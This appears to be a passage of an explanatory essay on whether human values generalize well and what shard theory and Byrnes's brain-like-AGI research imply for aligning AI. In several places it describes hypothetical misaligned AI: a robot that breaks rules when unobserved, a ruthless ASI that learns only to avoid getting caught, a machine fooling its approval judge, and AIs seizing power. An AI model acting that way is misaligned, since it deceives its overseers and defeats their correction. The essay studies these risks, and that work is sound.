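# What It Means to Say That Human Values Generalize Well

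## The claim and the five questions it leaves open

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose motives people can safely rely on. Some researchers in the field argue that human values generalize well, meaning that people keep caring about much the same things, and act on them tolerably well, in circumstances unlike any they grew up with. If growing up can produce values like that, engineers may be able to produce them in machines. Critics answer that human decency fails when people gain power, reflect for a long time or meet a skilled manipulator. The two camps often mean different things by "generalize well", so both can be right.

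In *General alignment properties*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner observes that physicists still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics, even though they now understand a friend to be made of something very unlike the solid body they grew up imagining. Turner concludes that people handle such changes in understanding "pretty well".

It is easy to describe an agent whose goal would stop working as its beliefs improved. Turner starts from AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent that weighs hypotheses about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected payoff, and gives a variant of it the goal of maximizing diamond. To work out how much diamond exists, this agent searches its fifty leading hypotheses for patterns of atoms that match a diamond. If the evidence then leads it to favor a physics without atoms, the search finds nothing, and every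 course of action may score zero, leaving the agent no reason to prefer one to another. Human affection does not depend on one description of the world in this way, which is a real achievement.

If the same physicist gained control of a country, nobody could fire them or take them to court any more. The quantum mechanics case is almost no guide to what would happen then, because learning physics didn't change what the physicist could get away with or who could push back. The physicist's affection for friends might even survive intact and cause the damage itself, by leading the physicist to put a friend in charge of every ministry.

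### Why alignment researchers look to people

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, treats alignment in *Giving AIs safe motivations* largely as a matter of controlling what an advanced AI wants, well enough that it does not turn against human control even when it could succeed. Developers cannot safely test an AI in that situation, so good motives have to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones "on the first safety-critical try", as Carlsmith writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Companies face a milder form of this problem every day. When Anthropic published a new statement of values for its AI model Claude, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles" to show good judgment in novel situations.

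People are the obvious place to look for a working example. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, called humans "the only known agents capable of general intelligence" and proposed neuroscience as a source of safety techniques. AI systems have since taken over a good deal of the work that set people apart in 2024, but people remain the one case of general intelligence whose values others have watched over whole lifetimes. The reasoning from people to machines goes roughly like this:

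1. People acquire their values during life, from fairly crude innate rewards combined with learning.
2. Those values hold up in conditions unlike the ones people grew up in.
3. Developers could train machines in a similar way.
4. So machines could probably acquire values that hold up, and alignment may be achievable.

Much of the claim's appeal comes from how crude the innate rewards are. Innate rewards are signals built into the brain that train a person during life. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gives the examples that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, and says there are dozens more. If people come to value honesty and friendship through rewards this simple, a developer may not need to write all of human ethics in code.

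Byrnes himself relies on a more modest, conditional premise. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he reasons that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if people cannot, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. This premise assumes little about human nature. But people might reach a good future together, through courts, elections and rivals who keep one another in check, and that would be weak evidence about how one human-like mind with far more power than the rest would act.

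Other researchers dispute the idea that developers could train machines in a similar way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be fatal to humanity, offer an analogy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who knew only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin, and veins to carry something like blood. Real robot arms work without either, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect machine minds to work without human kindness. Defenders of the idea offer a different analogy. No bird can lift a ton, but the same aerodynamics keep birds and cargo planes in the air. Neither analogy settles whether kindness is more like blood or more like lift, because that depends on how people acquire it.

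A researcher can reject the comparison with people and still be hopeful about alignment. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that AI systems may have quite alien motives but argues that they could still be safe if they follow instructions and reliably turn down chances to seize power. So if human values turned out to generalize badly, only one of the arguments for optimism would fail.

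An argument from humans to machines needs "hold up" to mean the same thing throughout. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of values mentioned above, makes an argument of this kind. It says that values others merely impose on us "seem likely to be brittle", while values a person has examined and endorsed are "more robust". This is plausible for people under everyday pressure, and it supports a conclusion about machines under everyday pressure. To extend that conclusion to a machine free to act as it likes in the world, we would need to know how examined values hold up in people with similar freedom.

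### Values, skills and new situations

A value, as the word is used here, is a lasting influence on what someone chooses and cares about. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) summarizes a theory by Quintin Pope and Turner that uses the word more broadly, for any influence on decisions that experience has reinforced and a context activates. Generalization is how a disposition learned in some situations operates in situations unlike them, and the difference between the two sets of situations is a distribution shift. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks from pictures of forks with three to five tines, and is then shown one with two or six. The new fork's material, shape and lighting are familiar, but its number of tines, the one dimension that matters here, is outside the range in the training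 pictures. The network may well get it wrong, while a person might at least wonder whether the object is really a fork.

Good behaviour in familiar situations usually fits more than one lesson, so it doesn't show which one was learned. The *Deep Value Benchmark*, a test for language models, creates this ambiguity on purpose. It shows a model examples of human preferences in which a deep value, such as a moral principle, goes together with some superficial attribute of the options. As long as the two coincide, a model that has learned the principle will make the same choices as one that has learned the attribute. Similarly, a child whom adults praise for honesty only when they can check the story may learn to be honest, or may learn to be honest only when a check is likely.

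The robustness of a value is the degree to which it keeps guiding behaviour acceptably, by a stated standard, under a stated change. Mineault and colleagues use the word more broadly, for an agent's ability to respond safely to unexpected inputs, which involves much besides values. They list the robustness of perception separately from the capacity for cooperation when they pick out human features worth copying. This separation matters because people's ability to recognize a face in fog is no evidence that they stay fair when they are rich.

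Values and skills can fail independently. Someone who moves abroad and wants to be polite may give offence for a month because their wish to be polite has generalized but their knowledge of manners hasn't. An honest accountant who turns to fraud still has all their accounting skills. A rough way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to supply the missing facts and see whether the behaviour changes. The polite newcomer apologizes and stops, whereas someone who never minded giving offence carries on. This test works less well when people have avoided learning the facts. Byrnes suggests that people constantly decide, without quite noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and that the decision depends in large part on which feels better. A person who looks away from a famine lacks facts about it partly because of what they care about.

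Byrnes's *Sharp left turn discourse* contrasts two slogans about AI that rest on the same distinction. Optimists say that "alignment generalizes farther" because a system with a robust motive to be helpful can apply it in a very wide range of situations, much as the newcomer can want to be polite in any country. Pessimists say that "capabilities generalize farther", and doubt that the motive is robust when a system keeps revising its ideas and even the concepts it thinks with. The optimists describe what follows if the motive survives those changes, so showing that a system is skillful in new settings doesn't address the pessimists' doubt about whether the motive will survive.

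### Five things to settle

Anyone who says that human values generalize well has to settle whose values they mean, which of those values, what kind of change the values are generalizing across, what they are being compared with, and by whose standards the result counts as good.

It matters which values are at issue. Byrnes thinks the human brain rewards people for seeing friends happy and also for seeing enemies suffer. Both rewards can give rise to values in the sense above. A desire for revenge that lasted through every change of circumstance would be extremely robust, but its robustness would not be reassuring.

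The change matters at least as much, and its size is a poor guide to how much temptation it brings. Learning quantum mechanics greatly changes a person's beliefs but brings hardly any new temptation, while a promotion to head of department leaves their understanding of physics as it was and may bring plenty.

Comparisons between minds also depend on which change is being considered. In *Claude's new constitution*, a 2026 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor said that most people are less virtuous than Claude. Another ranked minds by how well things would go if each improved itself into a superintelligence, and put Claude at the bottom, below an individual octopus. Both could be right, because the first was talking about conduct today and the second about the result of a long process of self-modification.

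Knowing that someone's values changed is not enough to tell whether anything went wrong, because that judgment also requires a standard. Evolutionary debunking arguments, for example, hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values. If someone accepts one of these arguments and stops favouring family over strangers, the family may think a value has failed, while the person thinks a mistake has been corrected.

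Different answers to the five questions produce claims that have little in common except the wording.

| | A nearly trivial claim | A very strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values? | Some people's | Any given person's |
| Which values? | Affection for friends | Everything the person cares about |
| Under what change? | Learning quantum mechanics | Unchecked power, with intelligence far beyond any human's |
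| Compared with what? | An agent that loses its goal when its physics changes | The best future anyone could have brought about |
| By whose standards? | The person's own, before the change | Those of everyone the person's choices affect |

The trivial claim is true if even one physicist still phones an old friend, and it is hard to find anyone who denies it. Nobody has observed the conditions the strong claim describes, but some people come fairly close to asserting it. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion expected a "great glorious future" from uploading their own brain (running a copy of it as software), as long as the copy raised its intelligence cautiously and took time to reflect. The same contributor acknowledged open questions about how far individuals share one another's values. Anyone defending the strong claim would need to answer those questions.

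### Some people, most people, any given person

What counts as evidence depends on whether the claim is about "some", "most" or "any". One well-documented case is enough to show that some people's values survive a change, and other people's failures don't count against it. Mineault and colleagues concede that humans wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, but some people's kindness could still last. Any single case is open to doubt, though, because the admirable person may have feared exposure or never faced the temptation in question.

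Testing a claim about "most people" requires counting people in a sample that the change did not select. Physics students roughly meet this condition, since few of them enrolled because of how they treat their friends. But most heads of state wanted the job badly, so their record could mislead about how a randomly chosen citizen would behave in office. The LessWrong contributor who ranked minds put the most careful human above a random philosophy professor and the professor above a random human, with a real loss at each step and wide variation within each group. On that view, some people's values generalize much better than most people's.

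A claim about "any given person" is even harder to establish, because a single exception refutes it and no ordinary sample can rule out every exception. Suppose researchers follow 300 randomly chosen people through some change and see no failures. They can then rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because at a rate of 1 per cent the chance of 300 successes in a row is about 5 per cent (0.99^300). But a failure rate just under 1 per cent could still mean nearly eighty million exceptions among eight billion people. A third contributor to the discussion thought the right temptation could corrupt every human to some degree, and said they would not trust even themselves with the One Ring, the corrupting ring of power in Tolkien's novels.

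The alternative is to know the individual. Anthropic writes that people usually trust an individual or a system in proportion to their insight into its intentions and abilities, which they gain from direct checks, a track record or both. But a track record covers only conditions the individual has already met. Under new conditions, one must rely mostly on understanding why the person behaved well before.

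How much of this must be true for alignment to work depends on the developer's plan. Byrnes wants to copy some human traits but leave out others, such as bloodlust and status-seeking. For that plan, it may be enough that the values of "some people" generalize well, if researchers can find out what made those people that way, and if the same cause still works without a human body, a human culture and a human pace of growing up. A developer who modelled a machine on people in general and hoped for the best would need this to be true of something closer to "most" people. Anyone planning to give a single machine irrevocable power would need to know whether that machine's values generalize well, however well the average person's do.

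## What shard theory and brain-like-AGI research each assert

A developer who hopes to copy what makes some people trustworthy needs a theory of how people acquire their values, and alignment researchers mostly draw on two. The first is shard theory, which Turner and Pope developed in 2022. The second comes from Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn and form motives on principles similar to the brain's. All three think that people learn their values during life, influenced by rewards that the genome builds in. They disagree about how elaborate those rewards have to be to produce a kind person, and therefore about how much a developer would have to copy.

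### How a reward becomes a value

Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. In both, a reward strengthens whatever led up to it. CHAI's summary of the theory gives the example of someone whose reward circuitry is activated by seeing a friend smile. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend the evening with this friend, so that similar thoughts come more easily next time. After enough such evenings, the person has a friendship "shard", a set of influences on decisions that grew out of similar rewards and becomes active in similar situations.

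Turner and Pope work through a simpler case more fully, though they warn that the details are speculative. A hungry baby sips from a pouch of apple juice. Innate circuits detect the sugar and send out a reward, which makes the baby more likely to reach for a pouch in plain view. At first this is only a reflex, but the baby's brain is also constantly learning to predict what will happen next, and these predictions gradually form a model of the room that includes things out of sight. When the baby later turns round, finds the juice and drinks it, the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, and links both to the thought that there is juice behind. A few years later, the same influence can shape a plan to go to the kitchen and ask an adult to open the fridge.

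Many shards form at once, and they can favor different plans. Turner and Pope compare a decision to an auction. A liking for juice adds weight to plans that lead to juice, a liking for company adds weight to plans that lead to a friendly adult, and the child somehow settles on one plan. The auction is only an analogy, and they guess that most shards pursue goals in roughly the sense that a thermostat does.

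The most important step for alignment is that the reward strengthens the thoughts that came just before it. The baby was thinking about juice and had no idea that reward circuits exist, so the child grows up wanting juice. If someone later offered to stimulate the sugar circuit with an electrode, a child who understood the offer could foresee a future with plenty of stimulation and hardly any juice, which would count against accepting because the child likes juice. Turner, on the website TurnTrout, sums this up as "reward is not the optimization target". The same reasoning suggests why people protect the values they have. If a pill would make someone slightly more comfortable with murder, a person who cares about others can foresee more murders and will refuse to take it.

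On this account, a value can outlast the reward that created it because it attaches to something in the world, but the account also implies that values weaken as situations become less like those in which they formed. Turner points out that people tend to care more about those they can see. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would send the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. Turner and Pope think this is because most of the rewards for helping children came from helping them face to face. They explain the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments similarly. In their view, people who followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks had learned obedience from parents and teachers, and the laboratory activated it. So if shard theory is right, some well-known moral failures occur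 when a situation activates normally working values too weakly or too strongly.

Turner concludes that "it seems OK if our AIs don't have 'perfect' shard mixtures". That is reasonable when an AI's options are ordinary and a moderate concern for people is enough to rule out the bad ones. It is less clear that moderate concern would be enough if some options were extraordinarily attractive on other grounds.

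### What crude rewards leave unexplained

In shard theory, innate rewards must be crude because the genome has no access to what a person later learns. Genes can build a detector for sugar, and perhaps a rough one for smiles, but not one for the thought of a friend, because the concept of a friend forms during life and the genome doesn't specify where in the brain it will end up.

This makes some ordinary feelings hard to explain. Turner and Pope describe someone who sends a drunken text message and feels embarrassed the next day. The embarrassment seems to act as a punishment, but no ancestor sent texts, and they admit that they don't really know what triggers it. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce jealousy over a partner who laughs at someone else's jokes, Turner said he didn't really know that either, then guessed at imitation, culture and painful memories of being left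 alone. Turner and Pope also leave out moral philosophy and most of what people pick up from their culture. These are large omissions in a theory of human values, since many people learned to condemn slavery without meeting a slave or a slave owner.

Other readers objected that political attitudes and personality traits are partly heritable, which seems odd if people learn their values from scratch. Turner replied that mathematical ability is partly heritable too, and the genome surely doesn't specify that either. Genes may change how a brain learns, for instance through the initial wiring of a region, without specifying what it learns. This is a good answer to the objection, but if genes can influence any value by adjusting the learning process, heritability can't count for or against the theory.

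It would count against shard theory if people grew timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, an example Turner and Pope invented. The theory implies that this doesn't happen, because nobody's history of rewards would have taught it to them. Hardly anyone would have expected it anyway, so the theory gains little by ruling it out. A more telling case is a pigeon experiment that Turner and Pope found and reported themselves. It concerned the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because of what one has already put into it, and one result seemed to conflict with their explanation of that habit.

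### What the human example proves

Turner and Pope have a separate argument for studying people, which doesn't depend on whether they are right about shards. Turner credits Pope with the habit of first asking how people manage it when some part of alignment looks impossible. For example, many people care about dogs. Since people are physical systems, some sequence of causes must lead from their genes and experience to that affection, and an investigator could in principle trace it. A formal scheme for making a machine care about dogs, by contrast, may have no workable version.

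Turner illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which humans are protein computers trained by aliens. An alien visitor mentions that its species solved alignment long ago. It trained a few billion of these computers with rather crude rewards, and some came out with values much like Turner's. The alien can't remember the method and can't promise that it works for greater intelligence or a different design, but it leaves the computers behind for inspection. Turner thinks that many alignment researchers should then stop their current work and find out how the aliens got that far.

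Turner and Pope claim that at least one process reliably produces minds that care about things in the world and, at least some of the time, about each other. They say this process runs within a single lifetime, so it can be studied. Turner explicitly does not argue that, because alignment works well enough in people, it will probably work in slightly smarter machines. Turner also allows that human brains may have some special feature without which they would develop quite different values, and says this would be important to know.

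With those limits, the argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove much about robustness. A person who cares about dogs shows that a mind can come to care about them, but only someone who has been through a drastic change and still cares about dogs can show that the caring survives it. Turner goes further and expects the first AGI to form its values in a way much closer to human learning than to the formal models. He may be right, but that is a forecast about engineering, and the fact that people care about dogs doesn't support it.

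Turner's *General alignment properties* sets out what researchers might hope to learn from people. Turner's list covers properties that would interest anyone trying to align an agent, whatever the agent is to care about:

- People care about real things, such as dogs, and not only about their own experience of them.
- They keep their values as their picture of the world changes. Besides the physicists and their friends, Turner mentions children, who still care about animals after learning that animals consist of cells.
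- They foresee changes in themselves. People quickly learn that anger will make them meaner, or that taking cocaine today will make them likelier to take it tomorrow.

Turner also raises the open question of how far apart two agents' values would end up if their designs differed slightly. The answer matters to a developer who gets a few details wrong.

The properties on the list describe how human values come to be about real things and persist, whether those values are good or bad. The values of a man planning a murder may have all of them. He hates a real person, he would still hate that person after a course in cell biology, and he may stay sober the night before because he knows that drinking makes him careless. A developer who learned to reproduce all these properties would still have to choose the values and find a way to instil them.

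### Turner's second look at shard theory

Looking back on the theory in an October 2024 entry on TurnTrout, Turner judged it "broadly correct". Turner wished, though, that the two of them had called it the "shard frame" and had set out their claims one by one, which would have made mistakes easier to spot. They had underestimated the work of explaining the basic intuitions and never got far into the more interesting parts. Turner also finds shard theory a less natural fit for chatbots than for systems that pursue goals, because it is harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be.

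By then Turner had moved on to experiments, partly because he was tired of arguing online. In one, he and his colleagues studied a neural network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese. They expected the network to have several goals, active in different situations, and they found them. When they subtracted a pattern of internal activity connected with the cheese, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the right-hand side of the maze. This is decent evidence that training by reward can produce more than one context-triggered goal in a small network, but it doesn't show whether human friendships form in the same way.

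A later experiment was less successful. Turner reasoned that a language model has something like a truthful mode that the context often activates only weakly, and that researchers could strengthen it by adding a suitable pattern to the model's internal activity. This raised the scores of early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on a truthfulness test by more than 10 per cent. But ordinary prompting worked so much better on the next version that the method could not beat it, and the project ended. In a January 2025 entry on a TurnTrout page about mistakes, Turner counts the result as "slight negative evidence" against shard theory. The evidence does seem slight, because a good prompt is itself a context and might already have been activating the truthful mode.

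### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes starts from much the same picture of the brain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides it into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and acquires its contents during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified in detail by the genome, which supply the innate rewards. A person's idea of justice is in the Learning Subsystem, but something in the Steering Subsystem made fairness feel good in the first place.

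Turner and Pope could accept all of this, and they borrowed from Byrnes the conjecture that the cortex learns from scratch. But in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes lists shard theory among explanations of human decency that are "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying". *Social drives 1* (2025) clarifies what Byrnes thinks is missing. It describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself, which is close to a shard. But Byrnes adds that the brain never stops learning, so it soon unlearns a desire that no longer predicts reward. On that view, a reward for seeing a friend smile would eventually teach people to care about smiles they can see, and they would care little about a friend in another city.

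Byrnes uses the example of a big spider to explain how the brain might solve this problem. Genes can build a circuit that responds to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If only a visible spider triggered punishment, people would learn to avoid it by shutting their eyes. For people to keep feeling bad about a hidden spider, the thought of it has to trigger punishment too. Byrnes proposes that a part of the brain that feeds into the reward circuits learns what usually accompanies the sight of a spider. When enough of that is present in someone's thoughts, the circuits respond as if the spider were in view.

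The same arrangement would allow news of a friend's illness to hurt even when the friend is a thousand miles away. Its explanation of how a value can generalize also differs from shard theory's, in which a value learned in old situations carries over to new ones with decreasing force. In Byrnes's account, the reward carries over too and keeps training the value in the new situation.

Byrnes attributes much of human social life to one hypothetical circuit of this kind. Its effect depends on whether a person feels the other to be a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other is thinking about the person at the time:

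| | The other is thinking of something else | The other is thinking about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: the friend's happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: the friend's good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

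Nobody has found this circuit. In a discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that scientists have not yet identified the groups of cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy, and guesses that these are among the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. The main support for the theory so far is that it explains many familiar facts about people with few assumptions. This is some evidence for it, but Byrnes knew most of those facts before devising the theory.

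### Pride without an audience

Sympathy Reward would make people want to help their friends, but it would also give them a reason not to notice that their friends need help. The simplest way to avoid noticing is to look away, but *Social drives 1* says people may also come to see the sufferer as an object, an enemy or someone unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever keeps looking than that people look away. Sympathy can also misfire when people do pay attention. By itself, it would favour slipping a sufficiently good antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from doing this.

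Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people behave well when nobody is watching. Suppose someone grows up among friends who admire honesty. The friends' pleasure at seeing the person hand in a lost wallet is rewarding, and soon the thought of their pleasure is rewarding too, just as the thought of the hidden spider is unpleasant. Years later the person finds a wallet on an empty street, briefly imagines how returning it would look to those friends, and immediately gets a small reward. Byrnes calls the resulting feeling pride. People get used to these small rewards, and Byrnes would not be surprised if a person had 10,000 of them in an ordinary day, many too slight to notice.

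This also helps explain patience. Byrnes thinks that a person who saves for three months to buy a car usually feels pleasure right away, even though they seem to be putting up with something unpleasant for a later pleasure. In his view, this is because the saver is already proud of being careful with money and may be telling friends how well it is going.

Rewarding good behaviour would not be enough to get this effect in a machine. Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button on noticing that a robot has followed the rules. Byrnes expects that the robot would end up wanting to be noticed following the rules, and would break them whenever it could do so unnoticed. The robot's reward depends on what the programmer sees, while the reward for a person alone with a wallet depends on the person's own thoughts, which are much harder to hide from. If Byrnes is right, good conduct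 in private doesn't have to come from a fear of exposure, and many human values can persist when no one is watching.

But Approval Reward doesn't determine what people will be proud of. *Social drives 2* says that people absorb the standards of their friends and idols, and that these standards could favour honesty or ruthlessness. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Someone with a strong Approval Reward who fell in with a gang might become proud of cruelty and remain cruel even in private. So on Byrnes's account, how a person behaves may depend much more on whom they admire than on whether anyone is watching.

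One reader of *6 reasons* reported testing this by deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character of their choosing. They then started to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and found that the deaths of people they loved barely affected them. This is one anonymous self-report, so it proves little, but it is what one would expect if conscience depends partly on an imagined audience. It also suggests that a person who can choose the audience has some control over what their conscience approves of, and a machine able to edit its own workings might have far more.

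### Why Byrnes expects ruthless machines

Byrnes explains human kindness partly to show why it gives little comfort about machines. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, starts by observing that an AI able to found a company and run it for years can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes sees only two realistic explanations for how such an AI finds actions that work.

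Byrnes uses "consequentialism" to mean that an AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do this, and they don't distinguish decent means from indecent ones unless someone builds that distinction in. A system given the goal of making a person happy may consider drugging them, and if it is punished for lying, it may learn only that getting caught is bad. Humans also make plans to get what they want, but Byrnes argues that they are mostly not ruthless about it because evolution gave them social rewards, and that nobody yet knows how to add the equivalent to a machine.

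The other explanation is imitation. Byrnes thinks that today's language models get nearly all of their ability from predicting what people would write, and that they have picked up some human decency by doing so. But he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know. In his view, developers will have to rely on consequentialism to go further, which will make AIs ruthless unless developers find a way to prevent that.

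A reader objected that developers already use a growing amount of reinforcement learning on top of imitation, and that the resulting systems might keep humanlike goals because they started from a human base. This objection has become more pressing since Byrnes wrote, because language models made real mathematical discoveries during 2026. Either imitation can achieve more than Byrnes thought, or reinforcement learning is already contributing more. If reinforcement learning is contributing more, researchers can begin to check whether models become more ruthless as its contribution grows.

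Byrnes leaves open the possibility that a machine could have Approval Reward, and *6 reasons* treats this question as central to much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. A reinforcement-learning agent will have Approval Reward only if developers build it in, and at present they wouldn't know how. A reader worried that, even if they did, the machine might tamper with its internal judge or learn to fool the people whose approval it sought. Byrnes replied with similar "strong concerns" but knew of no proof that the idea must fail.

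### An easy argument for safety and a hard one

Suppose neuroscientists worked out the social rewards and developers installed them in a machine. Byrnes describes two ways to argue that the machine would be safe.

The easy argument applies to a machine that falls inside the human range in every respect. Whatever is true of people will be true of such a machine, so we can predict its behavior from theirs without understanding why people behave as they do. The hard argument is for every other machine. It requires understanding exactly how innate social rewards combine with experience to produce a person's moral outlook, well enough to predict what different rewards and a different upbringing would produce. Byrnes remarks that nobody has yet written the textbook that explains this.

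Byrnes is sure that developers will need the hard argument. A machine is unlikely to grow up in a human body among human neighbours. It might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones, and Byrnes sees no clear pattern in people that would show how extra intelligence affects character. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but Noether was by all accounts a good person and Shockley was, in Byrnes's opinion, a terrible one. Neuroscientists will probably understand only part of the relevant circuitry. Developers might even take the machine outside the human range on purpose, and Byrnes raises the possibility of turning up compassion beyond anything found in people. Nobody has met a person with such a mind, so nobody can say from experience how one would behave, even if more compassion sounds like an improvement.

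Even the easy argument would show at most that the machine will behave as people do, which is reassuring only where people behave well. The machine's circumstances would also have to match those of people, as well as its nature. A perfect copy of an honest shopkeeper, running a thousand times faster and in charge of a national bank, has a human mind in a situation that no shopkeeper has faced.

Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving family, as some people hope to do, would not be enough without the right innate rewards. He notes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end in terrible injuries. A good upbringing works on children because they have innate rewards that respond to it. Even so, children keep learning after they leave home, and often drop habits that suited their parents better than themselves. A brain-like AI would also keep learning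 after release, when its developers would no longer control its environment as they did early on. Byrnes therefore thinks the innate rewards need the most attention, though childhood still matters, particularly for an AI that could take irreversible steps early on.

### Does kindness depend on human details?

Soares doubts that a machine will develop anything like human kindness by growing up among others. The optimistic view, as Soares reconstructs it, is that any young mind raised this way would learn that caring about others is in its interest. People are quite good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so the simplest way to gain the benefits of being trusted may be to be trustworthy.

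Soares replies that kindness was only one way to get those benefits. Our ancestors needed allies, and evolution happened to make them care about their allies to some extent. A different kind of mind could secure cooperation without affection by building a long record of keeping its promises, making its reasoning open to inspection, or merging with its partner.

Even if a machine came to adopt some of its partners' goals, it could still differ from humans in how many it adopts and how strongly, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices, and what it does about people who exploit it. Human tendencies in these respects come from our particular ancestry. Soares expects that a mind with very different tendencies would not strike us as kind.

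Brain architecture also matters, because minds with different designs can draw different lessons from the same experience. Soares illustrates this with empathy. People may understand one another using the same machinery they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy for the thought of someone else's pain to cause something like pain in the person thinking it. An AI might model people with one part of its system and manage its own affairs with another, and have nothing that closely corresponds to pain. The same training would then produce no empathy. Soares doesn't insist that human empathy works this way, but thinks that later reflection would widen the gap between minds with different designs.

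Defenders of shard theory answer that the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without having to breed birds for millions of years. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll to one side by changing the angle of their wingtips, and he worked out how to do the same in a machine after twisting a long cardboard box. Similarly, whatever selected for empathy in our ancestors left behind a learning process that produces empathy in people today, and researchers can study and adapt that process.

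This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that kindness requires our evolutionary history. It is less effective against the argument about details, because someone still has to find out which details matter. Wright had to pick out the angle of the wingtips from everything else about a bird, but he could tell within seconds if a glider couldn't turn. A machine whose kindness lacked a crucial ingredient might seem perfectly kind until a situation required that ingredient.

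Byrnes agrees with Soares that human kindness depends on particular features that a machine won't have by default, and with Turner and Pope that those features can be discovered and perhaps copied. A developer has considerable room for error if very simple rewards are enough to produce kindness, as shard theory suggests, but less if kindness needs a special circuit that responds to imagined opinions. If kindness also depends on people understanding others by reference to themselves, a developer may have to copy part of the architecture as well as the rewards.

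### The two accounts on the five questions

Turner and Pope's account and Byrnes's both imply fairly clear answers to most of the five questions about generalization, though none of the three set out to answer them.

| | Turner and Pope | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values? | Those of people in general, who care about one another at least some of the time | Those of nearly everyone; about 1 per cent of people, on Byrnes's rough estimate, have no inner motive to follow norms |
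| Which values? | Any influence on decisions that rewards have strengthened, from friendship to a fondness for doughnuts | Mainly compassion for friends and pride in doing what friends and idols admire |
| Under what change? | New beliefs about what the world is made of; also new situations, though with less force the stranger they are | The absence of the friend, or of any audience |
| Compared with what? | Idealized agents that pursue one fixed goal | A capable planner that has no social rewards |
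| By whose standards? | Mostly the person's own values at the time | Mostly those of the people the person looks up to |

Neither column lists unchecked power among the changes. Turner and Pope's examples come largely from everyday life. When a reader raised the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, Byrnes recommended looking at the historical record and offered no opinion.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about more ordinary changes. An honest clerk might leave a town where everyone admires honesty and join a firm where the most impressive people are proud of their sharp practice. If shard theory is right, the clerk's honesty should be least reliable in dealings unlike any at home. The clerk should also be wary of any step they can see would make them less honest, for the same reason a decent person refuses the murder pill.

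In Byrnes's account, the danger comes instead from a change in whom the clerk admires. As long as the clerk still pictures the neighbours back home, an honest act will feel good even in an unfamiliar transaction. Once the clerk begins to look up to the new colleagues, sharp practice may start to feel good instead. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward does little to make people hold on to their present desires, because they are mostly content to change in ways their friends and idols would admire. So the clerk might not resist the change, and might later describe it as growing up.

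## Which changes values are supposed to survive

The clerk who left an honest town for an unscrupulous firm faced several changes at once. The transactions were unfamiliar, the new colleagues were worth impressing, and fewer neighbours were around to notice a lie. If the clerk had stayed honest, it would be hard to tell which of these changes that honesty had withstood, and so hard to predict how honest the clerk would be somewhere else.

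### Five changes, and power

New knowledge may change only what a person believes the world is made of. Physicists who learn that their friends are made of quantum fields easily keep caring about them, because the friends act the same as before. Keeping the same values is harder when a discovery divides something that people had cared about as a single thing. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes imagines a medical technology that replaces DNA with a cancer-proof substitute called XNA. A grandchild with XNA could carry all of the family's genetic information but none of its DNA. A grandmother who wanted her bloodline to continue might find that she had never settled whether she meant the information or the DNA.

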